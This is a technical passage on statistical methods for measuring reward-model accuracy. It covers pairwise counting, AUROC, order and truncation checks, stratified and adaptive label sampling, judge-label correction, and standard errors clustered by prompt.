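2. Split the list into a better half and a worse half. Sort each half by reward score, highest first, using this same method.
3. Merge the halves by repeatedly taking whichever front response has the higher score. If it comes from the worse half, add the number of responses still waiting in the better half to the error count, because the model scored all of them too low.
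4. Subtract the errors from the number of pairs.

Suppose the gold ranking is A, B, C, D, E and the scores are 1.8, 0.7, 2.4, 0.3 and 1.1. The better half, A and B, is already in order of score. In the worse half, E scores higher than D, which is one error, and sorting gives C, E, D. Merging the halves adds three errors to the count.

| Response taken | Score | Comes from | Waiting in the better half | Errors added |
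|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.4 | Worse half | A, B | 2 |
| A | 1.8 | Better half | B | 0 |
| E | 1.1 | Worse half | B | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | Better half | None | 0 |
| D | 0.3 | Worse half | None | 0 |

The model made four errors in ten pairs, so its accuracy is 60%.

When the two front responses have the same score, the program takes the one from the better half, so that the tie doesn't count as an error. It then subtracts half a point for each pair that has a gold order but equal scores. The program initially sorts responses with equal gold labels by score so that they don't produce errors, and it leaves their pairs out of the total.

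With 32 responses, sorting saves almost no time, since 496 comparisons of stored scores take far less time than one model run. With 10,000 responses to one prompt, sorting replaces about 50 million comparisons with roughly 130,000 steps. For pools of ordinary size, direct comparison is probably better because the program can record the class of each pair as it goes. A classifier's preferences always need direct counting, since they may contain cycles.

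### Accuracy as the area under the ROC curve

When responses are labeled only "correct" or "incorrect", accuracy over correct–incorrect pairs equals the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which some of the protein studies reported. The curve plots the share of correct responses that score above a threshold against the share of incorrect responses that do, for every threshold.

Suppose a prompt has $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ incorrect responses, and the threshold moves down from the highest score. Each correct response it passes raises the ROC curve by $1/n_1$, and each incorrect one moves the curve right by $1/n_0$. Each step to the right adds a column to the area under the curve, and the column's height is the share of correct responses that score higher than that incorrect response. Adding up the columns therefore counts the correctly ordered pairs and divides by $n_1n_0$. If a correct and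 an incorrect response have the same score, the curve moves diagonally, and the triangle under the diagonal adds the half point for the tie.

Ranks give the same area without a curve. Give the lowest score rank 1, give equal scores their average rank, and let $R_1$ be the sum of the ranks of the correct responses. Then

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{R_1-n_1(n_1+1)/2}{n_1n_0}.$$

Without ties, a response's rank is the number of responses it beats, plus one for itself. The subtracted term removes each correct response's count for itself and its wins over other correct responses, leaving only wins over incorrect ones. In the example with 20 correct and 12 incorrect responses, a rank sum of 402 gives (402 − 210)/240, or 80%.

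Suppose that A, B and C in the sorting example are correct and D and E are incorrect. The correct responses have ranks 4, 2 and 5, so the accuracy is (11 − 6)/6, or 83%. The same scores gave 60% on the full ranking, but three of the four errors there were between responses that now share a label, so they no longer count. Accuracy on correct–incorrect labels is therefore not comparable with accuracy on a full ranking, even for the same pool.

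### Filling a table of response groups

Once the scores and labels exist, dividing the result by response group needs no further model runs. Narasimhan and colleagues define a table for this purpose in their work on fair ranking. With $K$ groups it has $K^2$ cells, and the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ contains

$$A_{i>j}=P\big(r(x,y^+)>r(x,y^-)\,\big|\,y^+\in G_i,\;y^-\in G_j\big),$$

the accuracy on pairs whose better response is in group $G_i$ and whose worse response is in group $G_j$.

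To fill the table, a program goes through every pair that has a gold order. The better response determines the row, and the worse one determines the column. The program adds 1 to that cell's pair count, then adds 1 point to the cell if the model ranks the pair correctly, ½ if it gives a tie, and 0 if it ranks the pair incorrectly. After the last prompt, the program divides each cell's points by its pair count.

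The following invented table is for a reward model that favours generator X.

| Better response from | Worse response from X | Worse response from Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 74% | 91% |
| Y | 57% | 73% |

If X and Y each wrote the better response in half of the mixed pairs, accuracy on mixed pairs is 74%. This is about the same as the accuracy within each generator, so the preference for X is visible only in the separate cells.

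Liu and colleagues' style table for RM-Bench has the same form, with correct responses in the rows and incorrect ones in the columns. A reward model scores six responses per prompt to fill nine cells, so 7,962 runs cover all 11,943 pairs. The individual cells can also separate effects that the class averages combine. Wang and colleagues list three cells for easy accuracy: one where the correct response is longer, one where it only has added Markdown, and one where it has both. An evaluator worried about formatting should look at the second cell and its counterpart in the hard class.

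Large tables can leave little data in each cell. The 20 generators in PPE's human votes would make 380 cells for pairs of different generators, with an average of about 42 votes each before removing ties. When the full table is too detailed, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest averaging over each row, which gives the accuracy on all pairs whose better response comes from a given group. For a continuous property such as length, they avoid defining groups by comparing the accuracy when the better item has the higher value with the accuracy when it has the lower one.

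### Keeping prompts separate

All these counts must include only pairs of responses to the same prompt, because the level of a reward model's scores can differ arbitrarily between prompts. Suppose the correct response scores 5.0 and the incorrect one 4.0 on one prompt, and on another they score 1.0 and 0.0. The model orders both pairs correctly. But if the evaluator pools all four scores into one ROC calculation, the correct response with 1.0 ranks below the incorrect one with 4.0, and the area under the curve is 75%.

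As the number of prompts grows, nearly all comparisons are between responses to different prompts. If 2,000 prompts have one pair each, pooling creates 4 million comparisons, and only 0.05% of them are between responses to the same prompt.

Pooling can hide a real improvement. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a small language model on preferences, scoring each response by the average log-probability of its tokens. The new method raised accuracy within pairs by 3.6 points, from 52.4% to 56.0%, but raised the pooled area by only 0.7 points. In one of the three training runs, accuracy rose by 1.25 points while the pooled area stayed the same. The scores came from the language model itself rather than a reward model, but pooling works the same way for both.

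Rescaling helps only partly. For PPE, Frick and colleagues rescale each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 before calculating a pooled area. This removes differences in level between prompts, but one extremely low score can push all the other responses to that prompt close to 1. An incorrect response might then score 0.98 and outrank a correct response to another prompt that scores 0.5. For pairwise accuracy, the evaluator should calculate each prompt's area separately and then take the prompt average or the pair average.

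### Checking the order of the responses

A preference classifier can score very well just because the better response always comes first. The corrected preprint by Kirin contains an extreme case, separate from its leak between training and test data. A small network takes a language model's internal states for two responses and outputs a number, which is positive if the network picks the first response. On 8,552 test pairs, its accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred response always first and 19.2% with it always second. In 75.8% of pairs, the network picked whichever response came first.

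Let $s(c,r)$ be the output with the chosen reply first and $s(r,c)$ the output with the rejected reply first. Kirin splits the output into

$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\,[s(c,r)-s(r,c)]}_{\text{content}}\quad\text{and}\quad\underbrace{\tfrac12\,[s(c,r)+s(r,c)]}_{\text{order}}.$$

If the outputs are 1.8 and 0.9, the network picks the first reply both times, but the content part is +0.45, so the network still slightly favours the chosen reply. Counting a pair as correct when the content part is positive gives an accuracy of 64.7%. This rule depends only on which output is larger, so it also works for a classifier that outputs the probability that the first response is better.

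The alternatives to averaging both orders use less information. The published figures imply that the network was right in both orders for about 19% of pairs, so it would score about 19% under the strict rule. It would score about 57% with half credit for conflicting verdicts, or if each pair were shown once in random order. Half credit is still reasonable for a classifier that outputs only a verdict, but averaging both orders is better when the classifier outputs a number.

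A fixed order can also mislead a developer choosing between saved versions of a classifier. When the preferred reply always came first, Kirin's network scored 83.0% after one pass through the training data, 94.9% after two and 63.0% after five. Averaged across both orders, its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 65.3% over the five passes. The apparent peak after two passes occurred because the network's bias towards the first reply was strongest then.

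### Checking the inputs and scores

Models have an input limit, and software often shortens long texts by removing the end. In the dataset Kirin used, both members of a pair contain the same conversation and differ only in the final reply, so truncation removes the text that distinguishes them. With a limit of 384 tokens, 649 of 8,000 held-out pairs (8.1%) were identical after truncation. In 615 of them, the difference lay beyond the limit, and the other 34 were identical to begin with.

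The probe had to give both members of these pairs the same score, and an earlier version of the preprint counted every such tie as an error, which put the probe's accuracy at 56.5%. Giving the ties half credit raises it to 60.6%, and leaving them out raises it to 61.5%. Keeping the end of each conversation instead of the beginning left only the 34 pairs with the same text. An evaluator should count the inputs that are identical after shortening, as Kirin recommends, and also the responses that lost any text.

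Rounding can create false ties too. Liu and colleagues show a reward model's scores for three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one scored 4.48, and one that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47. Saved to one decimal place, both would be 4.5. (A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66, which beats the correct response either way.)

It also helps to score the pairs with a trivial rule, such as always choosing the longer response. In Frick and colleagues' results, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently does this, got only 31% of the pairs from the programming test MBPP-Plus right. Choosing the shorter program would therefore have scored about 69%, more than all but one of the reward models and judges in their main comparison. A reward model's score of 60% on those pairs is therefore little evidence of its ability to find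 bugs.

The same model may not give exactly the same scores twice. When Kirin repeated an earlier run with the same settings, the network's verdict changed on 311 of the 8,552 pairs, mostly ones with scores close to zero, and accuracy differed by 0.55 points. Kirin suggests that the cause is rounding that depends on which pairs the computer processes together, but did not test this. The evaluator should save the unrounded scores from one run and calculate every class accuracy from them. The evaluator should also repeat the run before treating a half-point difference between two models as real.

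## Sampling by class when not every pair can be labelled

When people have to judge each pair separately, an evaluator can usually afford labels for only a few thousand pairs out of hundreds of thousands. A simple random sample gives a good estimate of overall accuracy, but it contains very few pairs from a rare class. Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a chosen number of pairs from each class and weighting the results back to the population. It has six steps:

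1. Define the classes by properties known before labelling, such as length, subject, generator or training overlap. Each pair must belong to exactly one class.
2. Count the pairs in each class and divide by the total to get the class weights.
3. Decide how many labels each class receives.
4. Draw that many pairs from each class at random.
5. Collect gold labels for the drawn pairs and run the model on them.
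6. Calculate the accuracy in each class and average the results with the class weights.

### Counting and drawing without a list of pairs

A program can compute the class weights from the group sizes. Suppose a prompt has 20 short, 9 medium and 3 long responses. They form 20 × 19/2 = 190 short–short pairs, 36 medium–medium pairs and 3 long–long pairs. There are also 20 × 9 = 180 short–medium pairs, 60 short–long pairs and 27 medium–long pairs, for a total of 496 pairs among the 32 responses.

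The program must multiply the class counts within each prompt before adding the products across prompts. If 1,000 prompts each had these responses, there would be 180,000 short–medium pairs. Multiplying the totals, 20,000 × 9,000, would give 180 million, nearly all of them pairs of responses to different prompts.

The program can also draw pairs without listing them all. To draw a short–medium pair, it picks a prompt with probability proportional to the prompt's number of such pairs, then picks one short and one medium response from that prompt at random. If it draws a pair it has already drawn, it draws again. Every short–medium pair then has the same chance of selection.

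### The estimate and its standard error

Let $n_c$ be the number of labelled pairs in class $c$, $M_c$ the number of pairs the class contains, and $\hat a_c$ the accuracy on the labelled ones. The estimate of population-weighted accuracy and its variance are

$$\hat a=\sum_c w_c\,\hat a_c,\qquad \text{Var}(\hat a)\approx\sum_c w_c^2\,\frac{a_c(1-a_c)}{n_c}\left(1-\frac{n_c}{M_c}\right).$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the evaluator computes it by substituting $\hat a_c$ for the unknown $a_c$. The last factor in the variance matters only if the sample covers a large part of a class, and the figures below omit it. They also assume that the labels are independent, which is too optimistic when pairs share prompts or responses.

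Suppose three classes make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the population, and a reward model's accuracies on them are 95%, 75% and 60% (invented numbers). The evaluator can collect 3,000 labels. The table shows four ways to divide these labels among the classes, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Allocation | Labels per class | Error, 90% class | Error, 9% class | Error, 1% class | Overall error |
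|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2,700 / 270 / 30 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 8.9 | 0.45 |
| Neyman | 2,452 / 487 / 61 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.44 |
| Compromise | 2,000 / 600 / 400 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.47 |
| Equal | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.63 |

Simple random sampling does about as well as proportional allocation. It has an overall standard error of 0.47 points and also yields about 30 pairs from the rare class. With so few pairs, the standard error for that class is near 9 points. An estimated accuracy of 60% is then compatible with a true value from about 42% to 78%, so the evaluator can't tell whether the model does better than guessing on these pairs. With 1,000 labels in the class, the standard error is 1.5 points.

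The weighted estimate is 0.9 × 95 + 0.09 × 75 + 0.01 × 60 = 92.9% under every allocation, apart from sampling error. An unweighted average of the 3,000 results from the equal sample would be wrong, because it gives 76.7%, the accuracy for a population in which the three classes are equally common, rather than for the population being evaluated.

Throwing away labels until the sample has the same class mix as the population would also be a mistake. In the equal sample, this would leave 1,000, 100 and 11 pairs, raising the overall standard error from 0.63 to about 0.75 points and the rare class's standard error to about 15 points. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) make the same argument about ordinary two-class classifiers in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*. They recommend building a test set that measures the error rate in each class precisely, then calculating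 the result for any class mix of interest.

### Deciding how many labels each class gets

The allocation with the smallest overall standard error is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. With $n$ labels in total, it gives class $c$

$$n_c=n\,\frac{w_c\sqrt{a_c(1-a_c)}}{\sum_j w_j\sqrt{a_j(1-a_j)}}.$$

Neyman allocation gives a class more labels if it is large or if the model's accuracy on it is close to 50%, where individual results vary most. In the example, it improves on proportional allocation by only 0.01 points. The compromise is 0.03 points worse than Neyman allocation but cuts the error for the rare class from 6.3 to 2.4 points, so it is better for an evaluator who wants to report each class.

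A simple compromise is to set a maximum acceptable standard error $s$ for every class that matters. Each of these classes then needs about $a_c(1-a_c)/s^2$ labels. At 60% accuracy and a limit of 2.5 percentage points, that is 0.24/0.025² = 384 labels. The remaining labels can go to the classes in Neyman's proportions.

Neyman allocation also requires a guess at the accuracy in each class, and a bad guess can make it worse than proportional allocation. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using datasets where people had already labelled every item, so the correct answer was known. They estimated average human preferences and the share of answers supported by their cited evidence. Both are averages over a fixed population, so the formulas for a reward model's accuracy apply to them too.

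One test grouped the answers of 19 question-answering systems into ten classes by an automatic judge's score, and used the judge's confidence to guess how much the human labels varied in each class. Allocating labels by these guesses gave a lower mean squared error (the average squared distance from the correct value) than proportional allocation for 13 of the 19 systems. The change in error ranged from a reduction of 49.5% to an increase of 71.7%. In the worst case, the top class got 5 labels instead of 25 because the judge's confidence in those answers was almost total, although people had accepted only 77% of them.

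An evaluator can instead label a small first batch and use the results to allocate the remaining labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues used at least a fifth of their labels for the first batch. Their basic version did worse than allocation by judge confidence on all 19 systems and showed no visible gain over proportional allocation in any of eight tests on preference data. Averaging its allocation with the judge-confidence allocation beat judge confidence alone on 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of the preference tests.

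Using the first batch both to allocate the remaining labels and to compute the class averages also introduces a bias, because a class's first results then affect how many more labels it gets, and therefore how much those results count in its average. The bias reached 1.83 percentage points in these experiments, and nominal 95% confidence intervals from the basic version contained the correct value only 75% to 91% of the time. It is therefore safer to base the allocation on accuracies from an earlier, similar evaluation. If none are available, proportional allocation with a minimum for each class seems best.

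The number of classes should also suit the number of labels. One of the preference datasets had 40 classes, and with only 100 labels to share among them, 30 classes received two each. Halving the number of classes gave a more accurate estimate. Two labels from a class can still contribute to an overall average, but they are too few to report the class separately.

An allocation that works well for evaluating one model may also work poorly for comparing several. When Liu, Zou and colleagues ranked the 19 systems with 100 labels each, they picked the wrong winner 14.2% of the time if they allocated labels by judge confidence, compared with 10.1% if they allocated them proportionally. Reward models are easier to compare because they can all score the same labelled pairs, so one shared sample with enough labels in every class is better than a separate sample for each model.

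### Weighting by inverse selection probability

The weighted estimate also amounts to counting each labelled pair as $1/p$ pairs, where $p$ is the probability that it was selected. Suppose the population in the example has 496,000 pairs, so that the classes contain 446,400, 44,640 and 4,960. In the equal sample, a labelled pair from the common class counts as 446.4 pairs, one from the middle class as 44.64 and one from the rare class as 4.96. The model correctly orders 950, 750 and 600 of the labelled pairs in the three classes, which together represent 460,536 pairs, or 92.9% of the population.

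This version also works when each pair has its own selection probability, as long as the evaluator records the probabilities and none is zero.

Mussmann and colleagues used such weights to count false alarms among billions of question pairs. They took all the non-duplicate pairs whose questions had similar numerical representations, about 12.8 million in the test set, and had the model score every one of them. They added a random sample of the other non-duplicates. If $D_{\text{near}}$ is the set of similar pairs, $D_{\text{rand}}$ the random sample and $W$ the number of non-duplicates outside $D_{\text{near}}$, the estimated number of false alarms is

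$$\widehat{\text{FP}}=\sum_{x\in D_{\text{near}}}\mathbf{1}[S(x)>\gamma]+\frac{W}{|D_{\text{rand}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{rand}}}\mathbf{1}[S(x)>\gamma].$$

Here $S(x)$ is the model's score for pair $x$, and $\gamma$ is the threshold above which it classifies the pair as a duplicate. Similar pairs have a selection probability of 1, so each counts once. A pair from the random sample counts $W/|D_{\text{rand}}|$ times.

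A plain random sample gives a poor estimate of the number of false alarms when they are rare. Suppose there are 10 billion non-duplicates and the model wrongly accepts one in a million, or 10,000 in total. A random sample of a million non-duplicates has about a 37% chance of containing no false alarms, which makes the estimate zero. It has about a 26% chance of containing two or more, which makes the estimate at least twice the true number.

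The method helps more when a larger share of the errors is among the similar pairs. Suppose 10 million pairs are similar and contain 9,900 of the 10,000 false alarms. Scoring all of them, plus a random million of the other pairs, estimates the number of false alarms with a standard error of about 1,000. A plain random sample of 11 million pairs, which takes the same number of runs, has a standard error of about 3,000. But if the similar pairs contain only 9,000 of the false alarms, the method's standard error rises to about 3,200, slightly worse than plain sampling. It is this large because each false alarm found in the random million counts as 9,990 in the estimate.

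An evaluator of a preference classifier could use the same design for a class too large to run in full. For example, the classifier could judge every pair whose responses have nearly the same wording, and a random sample of the rest.

### Classes that appear only after labelling

Some important classes depend on the gold label, so nobody knows before labelling whether a pair is a gold tie, whether people will find it close, or whether the longer response is better.

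Gold ties need only a small change to the estimate. Suppose the share of ties among the labelled pairs is $\hat t_c$ in class $c$, and $\hat a_c$ is the accuracy on the others. The accuracy over all pairs that aren't ties is then

$$\hat a=\frac{\sum_c w_c(1-\hat t_c)\,\hat a_c}{\sum_c w_c(1-\hat t_c)}.$$

If 10%, 40% and 50% of the pairs in the example's three classes are ties, the estimate becomes 93.6%. Using the original weights would give 92.9%, because the two harder classes would count too much.

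To estimate how often a classifier is right when it answers "tie", the evaluator can label a random sample of the pairs it classified as ties. Mussmann and colleagues suggest this method for rare labels in general. This method works because the classifier's answer, unlike the gold label, is known before labelling.

For other classes, a two-stage sample is usually the best solution. In the first stage, the evaluator draws a large random sample and gives each pair a cheap provisional class, for example by asking a language model which response is better and by how much. In the second stage, people label a chosen number of pairs from each provisional class. The class weights now come from the first stage, which adds some uncertainty:

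$$\text{Var}(\hat a)\approx\frac{1}{n'}\sum_c w_c(a_c-a)^2+\sum_c w_c^2\,\frac{a_c(1-a_c)}{n_c}.$$

The first-stage sample has $n'$ pairs, and $a$ is the overall accuracy. The added term is often tiny. The main limit is the number of rare pairs the first stage finds. Finding 400 pairs from a class with a weight of 1% takes about 40,000 first-stage pairs. At that size, the overall standard error of the compromise allocation stays at 0.47 points.

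The provisional classes will contain mistakes, so the labelled pairs have to keep their sampling weights even if their class changes. In an invented example, a judge sorts 10,000 pairs into 1,000 "close" and 9,000 "clear" ones, and people label 500 from each group. Of these, 400 from the first group and 10 from the second really are close. Each of the 400 represents 2 pairs and each of the 10 represents 18, so the estimated number of close pairs is 800 + 180 = 980. If the reward model orders 280 of the 400 and 4 of the 10 correctly, its estimated accuracy on close pairs is (560 + 72)/980 = 64.5%. Ignoring the weights would give 284/410, or 69.3%. The ten pairs that the judge missed account for nearly the whole difference, and because there are so few of them, the estimate is also rather uncertain.

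The hand checks of Mussmann and colleagues were a two-stage sample of this kind. Automatic labels identified the apparent false alarms, people checked some of them, and the researchers multiplied the estimated number in each group by the share that proved to be real false alarms. Their formula removes the wrongly labelled pairs from the false alarms but does not add them to the correct predictions. Doing both would raise the corrected precision of their first model from 9.5% to about 22%. An evaluator who corrects some labels by hand should update every count that each correction affects.

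### Pairs chosen because models disagree

If the aim is only to find out which of two reward models is better, labels for pairs that both order the same way are wasted. Both models are right on such a pair or both are wrong. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, therefore label only the pairs on which two models differ most. They first rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the whole dataset. For models $A$ and $B$ with rescaled scores $s'_A$ and $s'_B$, they then choose the pairs of responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ to a prompt $q$ with the largest values of

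$$\Big|\big[s'_A(q,a_1)-s'_A(q,a_2)\big]-\big[s'_B(q,a_1)-s'_B(q,a_2)\big]\Big|.$$

The study tested ten reward models on 10,000 response pairs, drawn from 1,000 prompts with five responses each. For each of the 45 possible pairings of models, the ten most contested response pairs were selected, giving 450 to label. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 labelled them. In a check of 200 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5%.

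The resulting ranking stayed almost the same over five runs with different prompts and generators, while rankings from ten random pairs per pairing varied much more. This stable ranking also differed greatly from the one on RewardBench 2. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2 but came last here, agreeing with the label on only 24.9% of its contested pairs. An older model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, came first with 91.6%.

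These percentages don't estimate accuracy in any population. When two models disagree about a pair and one response is better, exactly one model is right, so their agreement rates must average 50% however accurate the models are. The ten published rates average 49.9%. A model with a rate of 24.9% may still order most ordinary pairs correctly. Its low rate means that it was usually wrong when it disagreed strongly with one of the other nine models, and the rate would have been different if it had been compared with different models.

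Selecting the largest discrepancies may also affect the ranking. As with PPE's rescaling, one extreme score can squeeze a model's other scores together. The contested pairs are then mostly those with the other model's largest score gaps, which may be unusual cases for that model.

A random sample of the disagreements keeps most of the savings and does say something about the population. Let $d$ be the share of all pairs that two models order differently, which is known without any labels, and let $p$ be the share of these on which model A is right. If there are no gold ties, the difference in accuracy is

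$$a_A-a_B=d\,p-d\,(1-p)=d\,(2p-1).$$

If models A and B disagree on 10% of pairs, and A is right on 60% of 400 randomly chosen disagreements, then A is 2 points more accurate in the population, with a standard error of about 0.5 points. With 400 labels from the whole population, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. The calculation gives only the difference, so A and B could have accuracies of 92% and 90%, or 72% and 70%. To estimate each model's accuracy as well, the evaluator can use a stratified sample in which "the models disagree" is one of the classes, and also label some of the pairs on which they agree.

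### Correcting cheap judge labels with human ones

A language model can label every pair in a large population, but its labels may be systematically wrong. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to estimate and remove this error. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies the correction separately in each class, since the model may be reliable on some kinds of input and poor on others.

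For a reward model, let $\bar z_c$ be its accuracy in class $c$ according to the human labels. Let $\bar f_c$ be its accuracy on the same pairs according to the judge, and $\bar F_c$ its accuracy on all pairs in the class according to the judge. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat a_c=\bar z_c+\lambda_c\,(\bar F_c-\bar f_c).$$

The factor $\lambda_c$ controls how much weight the estimate gives to the judge. At 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. At 1, it equals the judge's result for the whole class plus the average difference between human and judge on the pairs that both labelled.

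In an invented example, a judge labels 10,000 pairs in a class, and the reward model agrees with it on 80%. People also label 200 of these pairs, on which the model agrees with the judge 82% of the time and with the people 76% of the time. With $\lambda_c=1$, the estimate is 76 + (80 − 82) = 74%. If the judge and the people disagree about whether the model is right on 28 of the 200 pairs, the standard error is 2.6 points, compared with 3.0 from human labels alone. The best value of $\lambda_c$ here is about 0.66, which lowers the standard error to 2.4 points and gives an estimate of 74.7%.

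Fisch and colleagues used a dataset of 2,727 summaries to estimate how often a summary was fully supported by its source. They grouped the summaries into ten classes by an automated judge's scores and collected more human ratings in classes where the judge was less confident. With 300 human ratings, their confidence interval was about as narrow as an ordinary one from 600. The guarantee for these intervals holds only for large samples, so they may be unreliable when a class has only 20 or 30 human labels.

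The correction may add very little once the classes are based on the judge's scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues separated the effect of the classes from that of the correction on their preference data, with a quarter of the items labelled. Without such classes, various corrections lowered the mean squared error by 3.5% to 38%. With ten of them, even the best possible linear correction lowered it by only 1.0% to 3.5%, because the classes had already used most of the information in the scores.

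When testing a reward model, an evaluator can use a judge to group pairs before people label them. The judge estimates the probability that the reward model chose the better response, and the evaluator divides the pairs in each original class into a few groups by that probability. People then label a proportional sample from each group, and the evaluator averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the population. A poor judge makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it, because every result in the average comes from a human label.

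### Choosing each pair adaptively

Active testing goes further and gives each item its own selection probability, usually updated as labels arrive. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a second language model, the surrogate, to predict where the tested model will do badly, and sample those items more often. To correct for this, they multiply the loss on the $m$-th labelled item by

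$$v_m=\frac{(M-m)+(N-M)\,u_m}{N-m},$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $M$ the number of labels, and $u_m$ the item's chance of being drawn at that step under random sampling divided by its actual chance. If all remaining items are equally likely, $u_m$ and $v_m$ are both 1. With 1,000 items and 100 labels, a first item drawn with five times the usual probability gets a weight of 0.28, and one drawn with a fifth of it gets 4.6.

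In text classification with Llama 2 models, across four datasets and up to 400 labels, the method reduced the error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% over all settings, compared with random sampling. The surrogate needed only a few labelled examples in its prompt, and a model with 7 billion parameters could serve as the surrogate for testing one with 70 billion. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to free-form answers by sampling according to how much a model's answers vary in meaning. It reports results close to those of an ideal Neyman allocation.

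Wrong labels can make the method fail. Berrada and colleagues had poor results in one setting, on a dataset of film reviews, and traced them to a large number of incorrect labels. A likely explanation is that the surrogate rates a mislabelled review as easy, so the review gets a low selection probability. If it is drawn anyway, the tested model appears to make a serious error, which gets a large weight. Human preference labels are often noisier than sentiment labels, so an evaluator of reward models should set a minimum selection probability, perhaps a fifth of the average, to limit the weights.

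Random sampling is also a weak baseline. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested an adaptive method called RobustASI on their 19 question-answering systems with about 250 labels each. It had a lower mean squared error than its uniform-sampling version on 18 systems, but a lower error than a proportional sample from ten judge-score classes on only four. It also exceeded its label budget in about 48% of runs, because it controls only the expected number of labels. There seems to be no comparable test on reward-model accuracy. For now, a stratified sample with a fixed number of labels from each class is the better default, and it guarantees enough pairs in each class that the evaluator wants to report.

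## Margins of error when pairs share prompts and responses

In the illustration with 1,000 prompts and 32 responses to each, suppose a reward model orders 80% of the 496,000 pairs correctly. If every pair were an independent test, the standard error would be only 0.06 percentage points. But each response belongs to 31 pairs, so a model that gives the worst response to a prompt the highest score gets 31 pairs wrong through one mistake. All 496 pairs from a prompt also share its difficulty, so if the model handles the prompt's subject badly, accuracy falls on all of them.

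Whether this matters depends on what the result should describe. If the population is these 496,000 pairs and the evaluator has scored them all, the accuracy has no sampling error. If the evaluator has labelled a random sample of them, the formulas for stratified sampling are enough. However, most evaluators want to know how the model will do on future prompts. The 1,000 prompts are then a sample too, and their number limits the precision. Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, makes the same distinction for leaderboards that compare every pair of entries.

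### The design effect

The design effect, a measure from survey statistics, is the factor by which such grouping increases the variance. With $m$ pairs per prompt and an average correlation $\rho$ between the results on two pairs from the same prompt, it is

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho.$$

The formula comes from adding the variance of each result and the covariance of every two results from the same prompt. With 496 pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 495 × 0.05 = 25.75. The 496,000 pairs then give as much information as about 19,300 independent ones. The standard error is 0.29 points, which is √25.75, or about five, times the naive 0.06. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be ten times the naive one.

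Using one correlation for all pairs is an approximation, because pairs that share a response are usually more alike than other pairs from the same prompt. In a pool of 32, each pair shares a response with 60 others and shares only the prompt with the remaining 435. If the correlation is 0.195 for pairs that share a response and 0.03 for pairs that share only the prompt (invented numbers), the average is again 0.05. In a pool of four, each pair shares a response with four of the other five, so the average is 0.16. An evaluator therefore shouldn't apply a correlation measured in small pools to large ones.

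Some pairs that share a response have negatively correlated results. If a mediocre response gets too high a score, it may wrongly beat better responses, but it is also more likely to beat worse ones.

The size of the correction varies widely across other evaluations. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared naive standard errors with ones that account for groups of related questions. The corrected errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which both have several questions about each passage. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on translations of the same question.

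*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a design closer to a response pool. Four language models each wrote a research proposal for each of 200 sets of papers, and a judge compared all six pairs of proposals for each set. Resampling whole sets gave confidence intervals 11–27% wider than resampling the 1,200 pairs individually. The increase was small partly because each set had only six pairs. The intervals describe the strength of the four language models, not the accuracy of a judge, so they are only a loose guide for reward models.

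### Standard errors clustered by prompt

The simplest remedy is to reduce each prompt to one number, its accuracy $a_x$. For the prompt average $\bar a$ over $n$ prompts, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_x (a_x-\bar a)^2}.$$

If the accuracies on the 1,000 prompts have a standard deviation of 9.1 points, the standard error is 9.1/√1,000 = 0.29 points. This matches the design effect calculation, but the evaluator didn't have to estimate a correlation.

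For the pair average $\hat a$, with $m_x$ pairs from prompt $x$ and $M$ pairs in total, Miller's clustered formula simplifies to

$$\text{SE}=\frac1M\sqrt{\sum_x m_x^2\,(a_x-\hat a)^2}.$$

The clusters should be the largest groups of related pairs. If one user wrote several of the prompts, all pairs from that user belong in one cluster. In RMGAP, each cluster is an original prompt and everything derived from it.

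### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap estimates the margin of error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results. It is useful when the estimate is more complicated than a plain average, such as a population-weighted accuracy. It uses only stored results, so the models don't have to run again:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the 1,000 in the evaluation, with replacement. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
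2. Include all labelled pairs from each drawn prompt, with their sampling weights. If a prompt appears twice, treat it as two separate prompts.
3. Recalculate every class accuracy and the population-weighted accuracy.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each result as its 95% confidence interval.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method and keeps all two or four responses to each question it draws. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* resamples papers instead of pairs of papers, because the same paper appears in many pairs. Resampling the responses within each prompt as well is unnecessary, because the variation between prompts already includes the randomness in the generator's responses.

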